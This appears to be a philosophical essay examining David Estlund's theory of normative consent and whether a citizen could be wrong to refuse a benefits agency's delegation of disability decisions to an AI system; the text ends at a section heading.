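# Normative consent and whether refusing AI delegation could be wrong

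## What does Estlund claim, and how does it bear on AI?

Normative consent is the idea that a person who would be wrong to refuse an authority has to obey it just as if she had agreed to it. The philosopher David Estlund proposed it in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), an essay about authority in general, and then used it to defend democracy in *Democratic Authority* (2007). Both works address an old puzzle. Most people think they should generally obey their government, yet almost nobody has ever agreed to its authority.

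The same puzzle comes up when a government hands decisions to software. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year, and its caseworkers get 12% of them wrong. An AI system would get 6% wrong, reducing wrong decisions from 12,000 a year to 6,000. A citizen named Mara refuses to accept the change. She doubts that the system will keep performing as well as the agency says, and that the agency could return to caseworkers after letting them go. If authority always needs consent, her refusal settles what her own duties are. On Estlund's view, they depend on whether refusing is wrong.

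### Authority and legitimacy

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. The command must add a new reason to act, namely that the person with authority told you to. A lifeguard who shouts that the current has turned doesn't add such a reason, because the swimmers' reason to come in is the current, and a swimmer who noticed it alone would have the same one. For Estlund, the sign of authority is that you must still obey despite some of the commander's mistakes. If you need to obey only when the order is right, you are following good advice rather than obeying an authority. He allows that every authority has limits, and that some errors are so grave that they remove any duty to obey.

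Estlund calls a state legitimate when it may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of how it produced them. He uses tax to illustrate the difference between legitimacy and authority. The state lacks authority on that point if its demand has no tendency to make it your duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately if it acts wrongly in jailing you for not paying. Suppose the benefits agency orders a claimant to return $900 that it overpaid. Whether the order gives her a duty to pay is a question of authority, and whether the agency may take the money from her bank account is a question of legitimacy.

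The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) divides the subject differently. It separates a permission to coerce, a power to impose duties, and a right to rule that includes both. Either of the first two can exist without the other. If you agree to do as a friend says while she moves house, you ought to carry the boxes she points at, but she isn't allowed to drag you back to the van when you sit down. An earlier version of the entry gives an example of the reverse, a justified military occupation. The occupiers may be right to use force while the inhabitants have no duty to obey, and the inhabitants may even be justified in trying to escape it.

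Estlund's claim is about authority, so if the argument succeeds against Mara, she has a duty to comply. Showing that anyone may force her to comply would require a separate argument.

### Consent theory and the missing consents

Consent theory is the view that no one is under another's authority unless they have actually consented to it. Estlund points out that nearly everyone accepts that consent can create authority; the controversial claim is that nothing else can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to John Locke, who held that adults have an equal natural right to freedom and so are not by nature subject to anyone's orders. More recently, A. John Simmons and Leslie Green have argued that each person has a right not to have others impose duties on her, and that only her own consent can waive it. The view is appealing because consent works much like a promise, and promises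 are among the least mysterious ways to acquire a duty.

A doctor knows more about your illness than you do, but her right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent. Estlund calls the jump from knowing best to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The new system's 6% error rate would halve the agency's errors, which is a strong reason to want it, but this doesn't yet explain why Mara would have a duty to go along with its decisions.

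Consent theory faces the problem that hardly anyone has consented to a state. Some immigrants swear an oath when they naturalise, and some officials do when they take office, but almost everyone else was simply born there. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent". Simmons accepts the consequence that existing states lack the authority they claim, a position called philosophical anarchism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is hard to see how a state could ever systematically secure consent from its whole population. If Mara rests her complaint on consent theory alone, it applies equally to the caseworkers, since she never agreed to their authority either. To object to the AI system in particular, she needs a reason specific to it.

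One way to reduce the problem is to count some people as consenting even though they never said yes. Actual consent may be explicit, like an oath or a signature, or tacit. When the chair of a board meeting proposes a date and asks for objections, silence is tacit consent. Locke thought that living in a country and enjoying its benefits also counted as tacit consent. Simmons is stricter. He requires that everyone understand the conduct as consent, that it be clear when and how to give it, that giving it not be difficult, and that the consequences of dissent not be too harmful. David Hume had already compared the citizen who stays in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Estlund's own objection to Locke is that a person can receive benefits without realising that anyone takes this for consent. Requiring consent was meant to let her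 decide whether to be under the authority, and in this case it doesn't.

Suppose the agency's form includes a line under which anyone who applies accepts automated decisions. A claimant who needs the money to live on can't bear the consequences of refusing, so the line fails Simmons's last condition. Severe consequences may not be decisive by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people buy health insurance to avoid something terrible and still owe their premiums. But people who buy insurance know they are making an agreement, and can often choose another insurer. A disability claimant is asking for support she is already legally entitled to, from the only body that pays it.

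Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under stated conditions, whether or not she ever does. A doctor with an unconscious patient may ask what that patient would have wanted. Political philosophers more often ask what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions. Normative consent is an unusual form of hypothetical consent because its condition is that the person chooses as morality requires. Mara has already said no, so the question is whether her refusal was morally permissible, not how she would answer. Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal can sometimes lack its usual moral effect, just as consent can when it is given under duress.

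### What AI delegation asks a citizen to accept

AI delegation means having an AI system make public decisions that officials used to make, with or without human review. Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) covers a wider category, automated decision systems, which includes any software that automates decisions about people "wholly or in part", in government or business. The benefits agency case involves three arrangements, and Mara might reasonably accept one and refuse another.

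The AI might only advise a caseworker, who reads the claim next to the system's recommendation and then decides. The agency then asks Mara to accept the caseworker's decision, as before, and also the caseworker's reliance on a source that neither of them may fully understand. COMPAS advises American judges in this way by giving them risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The judges still rule, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the tool shifted some of the state's power to Northpointe, the company behind it, and changed how judges decide. Advice isn't delegation as long as the caseworker really makes the decision, but it becomes delegation in practice if caseworkers approve whatever the system recommends. The 6% figure doesn't apply here, because it describes the system's own decisions and not what caseworkers would do with its advice.

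Or the AI might make the decision, which takes effect unless an official changes it after an appeal or a spot check. Mara then has to accept a machine's decision as binding by default and rely on review if it is wrong. Review is more reassuring when officials check more decisions. If staff recheck one claim in twenty, chosen at random, 95,000 decisions a year go out unread by any official, and about 5,700 of those are wrong.

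Finally, the AI might decide alone, with no human looking at the individual claim before or after. Mara then has to accept the AI's output as the final decision on what the agency owes a claimant.

In each arrangement, the agency claims the authority and exercises it through the software. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) similarly treats AI systems as "structural mediators of political power" and not as moral agents. So Mara has to settle whether an agency can put her under a duty through a program, not whether the program could be her boss.

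One objection is that she has nothing to consent to here. If the legislature already has authority over her, it can choose its own tools, and a new computer system needs her agreement no more than a new filing system did. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that a power with a sound justification doesn't need a second one. But they think automation often creates a new relation, either because outside firms start making choices that amount to policy or because the power itself changes. One such policy choice would be how many deserving claimants the agency may turn away to avoid paying undeserving ones. Their answer is strongest where the AI decides alone, and weaker where a caseworker uses it as one source among several, since the AI is then more like a filing system.

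We still need to ask whether it could be wrong for Mara to refuse, and whether her doubts about the system's reliability and about whether anyone could undo the change make it permissible for her to refuse after all. If they do, her refusal would free her without refuting Estlund, because on his theory a permissible refusal keeps its full effect.

### Who has written on consent and automated decisions

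Many writers ask whether people have actually consented to automated decisions, and find that they mostly haven't. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) faults both the European and the American approach to governing AI for "administration without consent". Stone and Mittelstadt, who give the main survey of the problem, say that valid consent must be informed and voluntary. People often don't know when a system is in use, companies keep its workings secret, and a model with millions of interacting features may be impossible to explain in a way a layperson could use. Consent may not be voluntary if the only provider of a service uses such a system, if every provider does, or if the one school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so they would most often be subject to systems that fail the test.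 Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best support automation where little is at stake, and they place more hope in democratic authorisation. Disability benefits are a high-stakes matter with a single provider, so there seems to be no hope of relying on actual consent in Mara's case.

Normative consent avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't require Mara to have had an alternative or to have agreed to anything. Opacity is a harder problem, because if she can't find out how the system decides, she may have good reason to refuse it.

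Some writers do go beyond actual consent. Chung and Schiff test the use of AI in government against Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, looking at explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and find that it falls short on all five theories. Their hypothetical consent concerns what reasonable individuals would agree to under impartial conditions, not whether one particular person's refusal would be wrong. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) offers a Reasonable Endorsement Test, on which an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. That test limits what the agency may do to Mara, whereas Estlund's theory would give Mara herself a duty. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) builds a formal model for deriving a society's consent from the consent of its members, and one of its conditions rules out any option that only a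 few voters accept. The agency could use such a model to determine whether the public as a whole has consented, but not what follows for someone who refused.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the expert/boss fallacy to rule by a superintelligent AI. Defenders of such rule would have to explain why greater ability brings authority and not just useful expertise. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know better, don't apply when the one who knows better is an AI. Donahue still rejects AI rule because it would leave a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together.

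Searches found no work that applies normative consent to AI, so anyone who wants to apply it has to build the argument from Estlund's own texts. This is difficult because Estlund offers a philosophical framework with few institutional details and leaves it to others to work out what it might recommend in practice. He also uses the theory to defend democracy and oppose rule by experts, partly by requiring that a political justification be acceptable to every reasonable outlook. An argument that starts from the AI's lower error rate and concludes that Mara has a duty to obey would use his theory to support something close to what the rest of his book opposes.

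## Why would a wrongful refusal leave a person bound?

Estlund doubts that people who have a moral duty to agree to an authority can escape the duty to obey it just by refusing. His argument starts from consent theory's own rules about when consent fails.

### The three parts of consent theory

Estlund breaks consent theory into three claims. The libertarian clause is that without consent there is no authority. The authority clause is that consent establishes authority. The nullity proviso makes an exception to the authority clause for consent that is null, meaning it lacks its usual moral effect because of a defect such as coercion. Not every defect makes consent null. If you lend someone your car without knowing that she will change the radio station, she probably still has your permission, but she arguably doesn't if you didn't know that she has no driving licence.

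Null consent removes one possible source of authority, but there may be others. A recruit who enlists under threat has no duty to obey his officer on the basis of his signature, though he might have one for some other reason. To rule that out, you would have to assume the libertarian clause, that there is no authority without consent, which is the claim in dispute.

In consent theory, consent must meet certain standards to create authority, but a refusal prevents authority without meeting any. A person who refuses after careful thought, one who refuses under threat, and one who refuses because she misread the form are all equally free of the authority. Estlund builds his argument on this asymmetry.

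Estlund looks for a good independent argument for the libertarian clause, since one might explain why refusals get this special treatment. The common claim that we are born free only repeats the clause if it means that no adult is under another's authority until she accepts it. Hume argued that because people are nearly equal in bodily strength, and in mental powers until education separates them, only their own consent could first have subjected them to anyone. But this equality rules out only authority that rests on being stronger or cleverer. Estlund accepts that freedom from authority is the default in the sense that authority always needs some moral basis, but the wrongness of refusing might be that basis.

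These replies leave the libertarian clause unsupported, but they don't show that it is false. Simmons and Green could still appeal to a right against imposed duties, but unless something else supports that right, the appeal seems to restate the libertarian clause as a right.

### Hardline and moderate consent theory

How much the asymmetry should trouble a consent theorist depends on which consents she already treats as null. A hardline theorist, in Estlund's terms, disregards consent only when it fails to express what the person really wants, as under coercion or serious ignorance. The hardline view implies that someone could make himself a slave by sincerely agreeing to it. A moderate theorist holds that some consents are null however sincere, such as consent to slavery or, in another of Estlund's examples, to having a limb removed for amusement. Most of the major consent theorists were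 moderates, because they thought people have some rights they cannot give away.

Estlund proposes that a refusal is null when it is morally wrong. A hardline theorist can consistently reject this, because she checks only whether a choice is sincere, and a wrongful refusal may be sincere. The moderate already treats some sincere consent as null on moral grounds, so she has to explain why she never treats sincere refusals the same way.

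A moderate could explain the asymmetry. Disregarding a person's agreement to become a slave protects her and leaves her freer than her choice would have, whereas disregarding her refusal of an authority adds to her duties, usually for other people's benefit. The moderate could hold that morality may override someone's choice about her own freedom only to preserve that freedom. So the asymmetry is something the moderate has to explain, but it doesn't refute her view. Estlund (2017) says in *Normative Consent and Authority* that it "by itself proves nothing". His case also needs an example in which a wrongful refusal does seem to have no effect.

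### What it means for a refusal to be null

Estlund says that if a refusal is null, the authority situation is as it would have been if the person had validly consented. He needs "validly", or an equivalent, to stop a regress. Without it, the imagined consent might itself be null, which would take us back to a refusal, and so on.

The authority situation covers only who can require what of whom. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, objects that we wouldn't treat someone who should have agreed to help a friend move house the same as someone who did agree. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, accepts this. If you agree to take my orders for the day, I may owe you some gratitude even before I give an order, but if you refuse and have to take my orders anyway, you have done nothing for me to be grateful for. He claims only that you would have the same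 duty to obey in both cases.

It may still seem odd to base a real duty on an agreement that never happened. Estlund replies that ordinary consent theory relies on fictions too. When a man signs at gunpoint, we treat him as if he hadn't signed. A consent theorist might answer that a forced signature isn't consent, so there is no fiction. But then Estlund can equally say that a wrongful refusal isn't really a refusal.

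The two fictions have different effects, however. Ignoring a forced signature leaves the man where he was before anyone threatened him, while ignoring a refusal gives a person new duties, as if she had consented. Enoch (2017) sets out the general worry in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. Consenting is the exercise of a power, and a power has to be exercised to have its usual effect, so it isn't enough that someone would have consented. Enoch nevertheless defends some uses of hypothetical consent. Estlund's comparison shows that fictions aren't suspect in themselves, but he still has to show that this one can create a duty.

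### The flight attendant

Estlund's main evidence is a story about a plane crash. A flight attendant is trying to help the injured and tells a passenger named Joe that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund asks us to suppose at first that she has no authority over Joe. Even so, Joe is wrong not to agree, at least in most versions of the story.

Now she starts giving him instructions. A consent theorist can say that Joe ought to help the injured, but must accept that her instructions have no authority over him, because he never consented to her authority. Boarding the plane didn't count as consent either, since Estlund assumes that a person can't consent without realising it. Joe therefore escapes a duty that a more decent passenger would have, because he behaved badly: "lucky for Joe, he is despicable." If you find this implausible, as Estlund does, you think that Joe's refusal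 was null.

Estlund says that Joe should obey the attendant even when she makes a mistake, unless the stakes are especially high. On his view, if she orders Joe to fetch the bandages from what is left of an overhead compartment, he should do it even though he rightly thinks it would be wiser to look for fresh water first. Her training and her good position to see what needs doing would give Joe reason to follow her as he would follow good advice, but only while she led well. Joe's duty continues despite her mistake, so by Estlund's own test she has authority over him.

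Edmundson imagines a passenger, George "Foghorn" Wilson, who starts ordering people about in a booming voice after a crash. The other passengers ought to do as he says, because everyone can hear him and they need to act together. Estlund later used tolerance of error to distinguish Foghorn from the attendant. He thinks that Foghorn's position lapses as soon as Foghorn points people in the wrong direction, whereas the attendant's doesn't.

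The contrast may be less sharp than this. If the other passengers are already acting on Foghorn's slightly mistaken plan, Joe could do more harm by going his own way, so the need to act together can also give people a reason to follow a mistaken order. Estlund replies that if we must obey Foghorn even when he is wrong, he begins to look like an authority. This reply preserves the definition of authority, but it makes the fact that mistaken orders can bind weaker evidence that the attendant's authority comes from a duty to consent.

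Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, reads stories like Joe's differently, as cases where each person's duty is to get a morally urgent task done efficiently. This sometimes means following a leader, but on this reading there is no duty to consent to the leader's authority, and any duty to obey would cover only orders that serve the task. That limit alone is not much of a problem for Estlund, who expects every authority to have limits. Hall's point about efficiency is a more serious problem. Arguing takes time, and an attendant can't plan if she can't count on her helpers, so efficiency could also explain the bandages.

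A variation on the story would help to decide between them. Suppose Joe can get the water first without delaying anyone, upsetting the plan or weakening the attendant's control over the others. If his only duty is to help efficiently, he should get the water. If the attendant has authority over him, he has at least some duty to fetch the bandages first because she told him to. Many people will be less sure about this version than about the original. The original story makes it hard to believe that Joe's refusal frees him to ignore the attendant, but it is weaker evidence that he has a duty to obey her just because she gave the order.

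### The argument in nine steps

Another critic, Henry Richardson, doubted that an imaginary choice could affect actual people's duties. Estlund answered by writing out the argument in nine steps. In the version below, refusing means saying no when asked.

1. If a person's refusal of an authority is null, her authority situation is what it would have been if she had consented. (Definition.)
2. If she had consented to the authority, this would have established it. (Assumption.)
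3. So a null refusal leaves her under the authority. (From 1 and 2.)
4. A refusal to consent to an authority is null if it is wrong. (Assumption.)
5. So a person who wrongly refuses an authority is under it. (Estlund derives this from 1 and 4, though it also needs 2.)
6. If she has simply never consented, this blocks the authority only if a refusal would have blocked it, had she had the chance to refuse. (Assumption.)
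7. So the fact that she never consented doesn't block the authority if it would have been wrong for her to refuse. (From 5 and 6.)
8. It would have been wrong for someone who lives in a competent epistemic democracy, meaning one with some tendency to make good decisions, to refuse its authority. The democracy must also meet certain other conditions. (Assumption.)
9. So that person is under its authority whether or not she has consented. (From 2, 5, 7 and 8.)

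Consent theorists already accept step 2, leaving aside coercion and the like, but they will reject step 4, Estlund's distinctive claim. Frank (2016), in *Against Normative Consent*, finds it odd that having a duty to consent should put you in the same position as having consented, and says it is an open question what follows from a refusal. Normally, if you ought to make a promise and don't, other people can blame you, but they can't hold you to a promise you never made.

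Joe's case suggests that authority is sometimes an exception, but one story cannot establish the claim in step 4 that it always is. In 2005 Estlund had claimed only that wrongful non-consent is "often" null. He thinks that some wrongful refusals keep their force, such as a refusal to lend your car to a friend who has often lent you his.

Estlund doesn't claim to have proved step 4. He calls normative consent a provisional leap, meaning an assumption that would make for a promising theory and that we have no strong reason to think false. He compares it to Darwin's theory, which needed a mechanism by which parents pass traits to their offspring and was worth developing before there was good evidence for one. Estlund adds that a theory's attractions are no evidence that its assumptions are true. An argument that relies on step 4 can therefore show what Mara's duties would be if Estlund is right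 about wrongful refusals, but a committed consent theorist may reasonably decline to accept step 4.

### What the argument implies for Mara

Mara had the chance to consent and refused, so her case doesn't need steps 6 and 7. Steps 1 to 5 imply that if her refusal is wrong, she is under the authority she refused. These steps apply to anyone and don't mention disability claims, error rates or software. Those details have to enter at step 8, which for Mara would be the claim that it is wrong for her to refuse to be under the authority of the agency's automated decisions.

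Estlund's step 8 doesn't establish this. It concerns a whole democratic system, and a person could be wrong to refuse the system while remaining free to refuse a new arrangement within it. The lower error rate isn't enough to establish it either. Joe's refusal is wrong partly because the attendant is trained, but also because passengers are injured and time is short. The agency's claimants also have a serious need, but caseworkers are already deciding claims, so Mara isn't refusing the only help available.

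Suppose the new step 8 is true anyway. Mara later receives disability benefits, and the system mistakenly orders her to repay $900. She has checked the figures and knows the order is wrong. Because an authority's orders can be binding even when some are mistaken, she may have to pay first and appeal afterwards, though perhaps not if she needs the $900 for rent. A decision that rejects her claim is different, because it doesn't order her to do anything. Normative consent therefore bears more directly on the agency's demands, such as that she repay money or attend a medical examination, than on its refusals to pay.

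If the new step 8 is false, the argument doesn't establish that Mara has a duty to obey. Estlund describes this part of his theory as truly voluntaristic, meaning that when accepting and refusing an authority are both permissible, the choice is yours. Mara wouldn't need to prove that the system is unreliable, and she could even be mistaken about it, as long as it is permissible to refuse based on her doubts. Estlund leaves open whether authority can have other bases, so the agency might still have authority over her, but not on the ground that she should have consented.

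### The opportunity objection

Most people have never had Mara's chance to refuse. A benefits agency could bring in an AI system without asking anyone. A person can't wrongly refuse an offer that nobody made to her, so it seems normative consent can't apply to her. Estlund calls this the opportunity objection.

Estlund answers this objection with two cases about a woman named Jodi. In the first, someone offers her the chance to consent to an authority. It would be wrong for her to refuse, and a refusal would be null, so she is under the authority whatever she says. The second case is the same except that nobody makes the offer. The objector has to say that Jodi is now free of the authority. But the offer wouldn't have let her choose whether to be under the authority, so Estlund concludes that she loses nothing of moral importance when nobody makes it.

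This reply adds a premise missing from the nine steps, namely that people whom nobody asked are in the same position as people who were asked and wrongly refused. Step 7 is only the claim that never having consented doesn't block the authority, which isn't enough to establish it. The argument therefore needs the added premise to reach step 9 for people whom nobody asked. The comparison between the two Jodis is meant to show that this premise is true.

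One might object that asking Jodi respects her right to decide for herself, whatever she answers. Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last word about your own life, and nonalienation, which is living in keeping with your own deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty. But Jodi doesn't have the last word even when somebody asks her, since a wrongful refusal has no effect. Anyone who thinks sovereignty is decisive should therefore reject Estlund's argument earlier, at step 4, and wouldn't be satisfied if the authority simply asked more people.

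Being asked can matter for a more practical reason. An agency that wants people's agreement has to tell them what they would be agreeing to, and their questions may bring out a problem or lead to better terms. Estlund's reply assumes we already know that refusing would be wrong. In a plane crash we do know, more or less. With a new AI system, whether refusing is wrong may depend on what the agency tells people about who checks the decisions, how to appeal, and what happens if the system gets worse. If the agency has asked nobody and explained nothing, we first have to decide which offer to imagine. The agency could too easily imagine a full and honest explanation that it never gave, then hold people to the answer they ought to have given. Estlund's reply is sound for an offer with settled terms, but it doesn't allow an authority to choose the terms afterwards.

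The imaginary offer itself raises a deeper difficulty. Koltonski (2013), in an article also called *Normative Consent and Authority*, argues that the account is incoherent because it relies on a hypothetical situation that its own principle makes morally impossible. Jodi's case illustrates the problem. Just before she answers, she is supposed to be considering a new authority that her consent would create. But if it would be wrong for her to refuse, Estlund's principle implies that she is already under that authority, even if nobody asks for her consent. So she never has a duty to create the authority before it exists.

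Estlund says that a person in Jodi's position should ask whether refusing would be wrong even if no authority were already present. He compares her to a passenger who is asked to follow the driver's instructions about looking after the car. The passenger can believe that nobody has authority without consent and still see that refusing would be rude and perhaps wrong. This shows that people can weigh the reasons for consenting without first settling whether they are already under an authority. But it only partly answers the charge of incoherence, because part of the reason to consent may be that consenting would create a duty to obey. If the duty already exists, consenting can reassure other people that you will do as you should, but it can't create the duty.

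The crash gives Estlund better support on the narrower question of whether anyone has to ask. If the attendant simply pointed at Joe and told him to fetch the bandages, few people would say that he may ignore her because she didn't ask for his agreement. If Joe has a duty to obey in both versions, it can't depend on his having had a chance to refuse. But then it is harder to see what his duty to agree adds, since the passengers' injuries and the attendant's training might explain his duty to obey without it.

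## Does the duty to consent add anything to the reasons behind it?

If the passengers' injuries and the flight attendant's training already give Joe a duty to obey her, his duty to consent doesn't help explain why he must obey. In 2005 Estlund named this the direct authority objection. He later called the general form the bypass objection, because the facts explain the authority directly, without consent. If the objection is right, showing that Mara is wrong to refuse won't explain why she has to obey.

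### Thomson's objection to hypothetical consent

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the problem for every kind of hypothetical consent in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She argued that what matters is "whatever it is about the thing that makes it worthy of consent", not the fact that a person would consent to it. Suppose a doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live and the transfusion will save her, and these reasons seem enough to make it permissible without appealing to her hypothetical consent.

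Enoch sets out this line of thought as the Transitivity Argument. Applied to Joe, it goes like this:

1. The attendant has authority over Joe because he ought to consent to it.
2. He ought to consent because of the injuries and her training.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the attendant has authority because of the injuries and her training.
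5. So Joe's duty to consent does no work in justifying her authority.

Enoch considers whether "because" might change its meaning between steps 1 and 2. Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, gives the example of an unconscious mobster who would agree to a transfusion only so that he could live to kill a witness. His motive explains why he would agree, but it isn't a good reason to treat him, so his hypothetical consent might matter separately. Hagemeier points out that this doesn't help Estlund, because Joe's duty to consent rests on good moral reasons, whatever his motives are.

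However, step 5 doesn't follow from the rest. Suppose you owe a parking fine because you parked illegally, and parking there was illegal because of a sign. It follows that you owe the fine because of the sign, but not that the illegality is irrelevant. In 2005, Estlund denied that a "sufficient moral basis" carries over from one step to the next. In later work he gave the same kind of reply as this one. He was willing to grant step 3 for the sake of argument, and he pointed out that step 1 is simply his own theory. The later reply is better because it doesn't require him to explain why the basis fails to carry over.

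Thomson's remark can also be read as a denial of step 1. The injuries and the attendant's training might produce both a duty to consent and a duty to obey, without either duty producing the other. In the same way, rain wets the road and fills the gutters, but the wet road doesn't fill the gutters. Estlund replies that a duty to consent can be a basis for authority even though it has a basis of its own. This is true, but it doesn't show that the duty to consent actually is a basis for authority.

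### Estlund's replies

Estlund argues that facts can guarantee something without explaining it. Someone who has won an Olympic gold medal in gymnastics must be strong, but the medal isn't why she is strong. So even if the facts that make refusing wrong guarantee authority, they might not explain it. This defeats a careless version of the objection. But if Joe asked why he should do as the attendant says, we would mention the injuries and the attendant's training, so these facts seem to explain the authority as well as guarantee it.

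Estlund also argues that the person deciding whether to consent faces a different question from the philosopher. He compares this to John Rawls's theory of justice, where imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. They ask what would get them the most of certain basic goods, whereas Rawls asks what is just. Likewise, Joe has to ask whether it would be wrong to refuse to consent to the attendant's authority if she didn't already have any, while the philosopher asks whether she has it. Estlund concedes that the contrast is clearer for Rawls, since Joe's question is already about moral duty.

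This reply shows that the theory isn't circular, because Joe can answer his question without first answering the philosopher's. But two different questions can still have the same answer for the same reasons. Frank builds a dilemma on this point, and describes it as a stronger form of the direct authority objection. You already have a duty not to kill your neighbour for pleasure, so it would be pointless to require you to agree not to. Frank concludes that the consent is superfluous if the duty behind it has the same content as the agreement.

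If the contents differ, Frank thinks you must have some choice about how to fulfil the duty. Suppose you promised to lend each of your neighbours one garden tool a month. When a neighbour comes round, you must agree to lend something, but you could offer the rake and keep the hedge trimmer. Similarly, someone with a general duty to help others could choose to help in a way that doesn't involve agreeing to obey the state.

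But a general duty doesn't always leave a choice. If Joe ought to help the injured and can do so only by agreeing to follow the one person organising the rescue, he has to agree. Frank's argument is stronger against the benefits agency, because Mara could help disabled claimants in other ways, such as supporting better training for caseworkers.

Estlund admitted in 2005 that his answer was only partial. A critic could accept that a duty to consent would create authority where there was none, but insist that wherever there is such a duty, authority already exists. He replied that it isn't clear why the two should always coincide, so the burden of proof is on the critic. But there is a simple explanation, since the same facts produce both the duty to consent and the duty to obey. An urgent need and a competent organiser are good reasons both to agree to take orders and to take them.

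Estlund takes a similar attitude to unproved premises in *Reply to Commentators* (2009). Enoch had complained in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that another part of the theory lacked positive argument. Estlund answered that every argument rests on some undefended premises, and that a philosopher may accept a premise unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. That is reasonable, but the direct authority objection does provide such a reason, because it offers a simpler explanation of the same duty.

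Estlund's most interesting reply, from his later work, is that the failure of a power can help explain an outcome if the power usually works. He accepts that it would be bizarre to explain his baldness by saying that he was powerless to prevent it. But if he could generally prevent baldness in other people, and his power failed only in his own case, the failure would help explain why he is bald. Refusing consent is also a power that usually works, so Estlund thinks that when a refusal fails because it is wrong, the failure helps explain why there is authority.

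This means the wrongness of refusing can explain why Joe's refusal didn't prevent the attendant's authority, but not where her authority came from. If a warehouse burns down after its sprinklers fail, the failure is part of the explanation, but something else must have started the fire. Similarly, if you turn down a job and your refusal somehow has no effect, you still aren't an employee until you accept. To explain the attendant's authority, Estlund has to say that a null refusal puts Joe in the position of someone who consented.

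### Does a null refusal amount to consent?

Hagemeier argues that the duty to consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. If a gangster makes you join his gang at gunpoint, it makes sense to treat you as having refused, because you wanted to refuse. If you sincerely want to join, it is more natural to say that your agreement has no effect than to treat you as having refused. A wrongful refusal is like the willing recruit's agreement, since the person means it and the problem is what she has chosen. Hagemeier concludes that a wrongful refusal is merely ineffective, and that this isn't the same as consent.

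Hagemeier takes the suggestion from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who adds that if a person's refusal is null, we might be allowed to keep asking her until she agrees. Normally we should accept the first "no". On this view, the agency could keep asking Mara to accept the AI system, but it couldn't treat her as if she had said yes.

Hagemeier also says that when a refusal is ineffective, there is neither authority nor an absence of authority. That can't be quite right, because Joe either has a duty to obey the attendant or he doesn't. Estlund accepts that authority always needs some moral basis, so if Joe's refusal is merely ineffective and nothing else provides a basis, he has no duty to obey.

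Estlund could answer that he treats the whole fact that Joe didn't consent as null, not just the act of saying no. If we set that fact aside, only consent is left. But his own account of null consent makes this answer harder to accept. He insists that null consent implies only that no authority comes from that consent. The exact parallel would be that a null refusal implies only that no freedom comes from that refusal. Estlund instead defines a null refusal as one that leaves a person where consent would have left her. This goes further than the parallel, so it needs a separate defence.

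Koltonski's charge of incoherence in *Normative Consent and Authority* concerns the same comparison. As Estlund understands the charge, we have to imagine a world just like ours except that authority there depends on consent, and ask what Joe's position would be if he consented. But two worlds can't differ morally unless they differ in some nonmoral way. So if authority doesn't depend on consent in our world, it can't in a world that is otherwise the same.

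Estlund replies that the imagined world only has to be logically possible, meaning we can describe it without contradiction. He and consent theorists disagree about whether it is also morally possible. His reply seems to answer the charge of incoherence, since we often work out what would follow from a moral principle we reject. But it gives the theory little positive support. Estlund rejects the claim that authority always depends on consent, and it isn't obvious why Joe's real duties should match the ones he would have if that claim were true.

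### Reasons to agree that aren't reasons to obey

The duty to consent would clearly add something if the reasons for agreeing to an authority were different from the reasons for obeying it. In 2005 Estlund tried to show this with the theory that urgent tasks create authority. If someone's religion is true, building a temple to her god might be enormously valuable, but you still have no duty to obey her orders to help build it. You may well have a duty to obey someone who is organising a rescue at sea. Estlund's explanation is that it would be wrong to refuse the rescuer's authority but not the temple builder's. But we then need to know why you may refuse the temple builder, and the answer would probably also explain directly why you needn't obey her.

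Estlund's tax example is stronger. Suppose your fair share of the cost of national defence is $1,000 and the state mistakenly asks for $1,050. A duty to pay your fair share doesn't cover the extra $50. But it might be wrong to refuse the authority of a state that honestly tries to divide the costs fairly, even if you know it will sometimes make mistakes. If you had consented to that authority, you would owe the extra $50 too. A critic could reply that the state can't collect taxes if people pay only what they think is fair, which is a direct reason to pay. Still, the duty to consent explains something here that the duty of fairness doesn't.

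In 2011 Estlund separated the two kinds of reason more sharply. He argued that people ought to promise to obey because the promise itself, rather than the obedience, contributes to the important task of getting everyone committed to obeying the law. Part of the value of a promise is that it assures other people that you will obey, but only a real promise can do this. If Mara's neighbours hear her refuse, the fact that she ought to have promised doesn't reassure them. The need for assurance may explain why she should have said yes, but it doesn't explain why we should treat her as if she had.

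Refusing could also be wrong only because it is rude. Estlund suggests this as one possible reason a passenger should agree to a driver's instructions about looking after the car. The rudeness of refusing isn't a reason to obey the instructions, so here the duty to consent would add something to the facts behind it. But it is hard to believe that being rude to the driver binds you to her orders as fully as a promise to follow them would. The theory is more convincing in cases like Joe's, but there the duty to consent also looks more redundant.

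### Does the attendant have authority at all?

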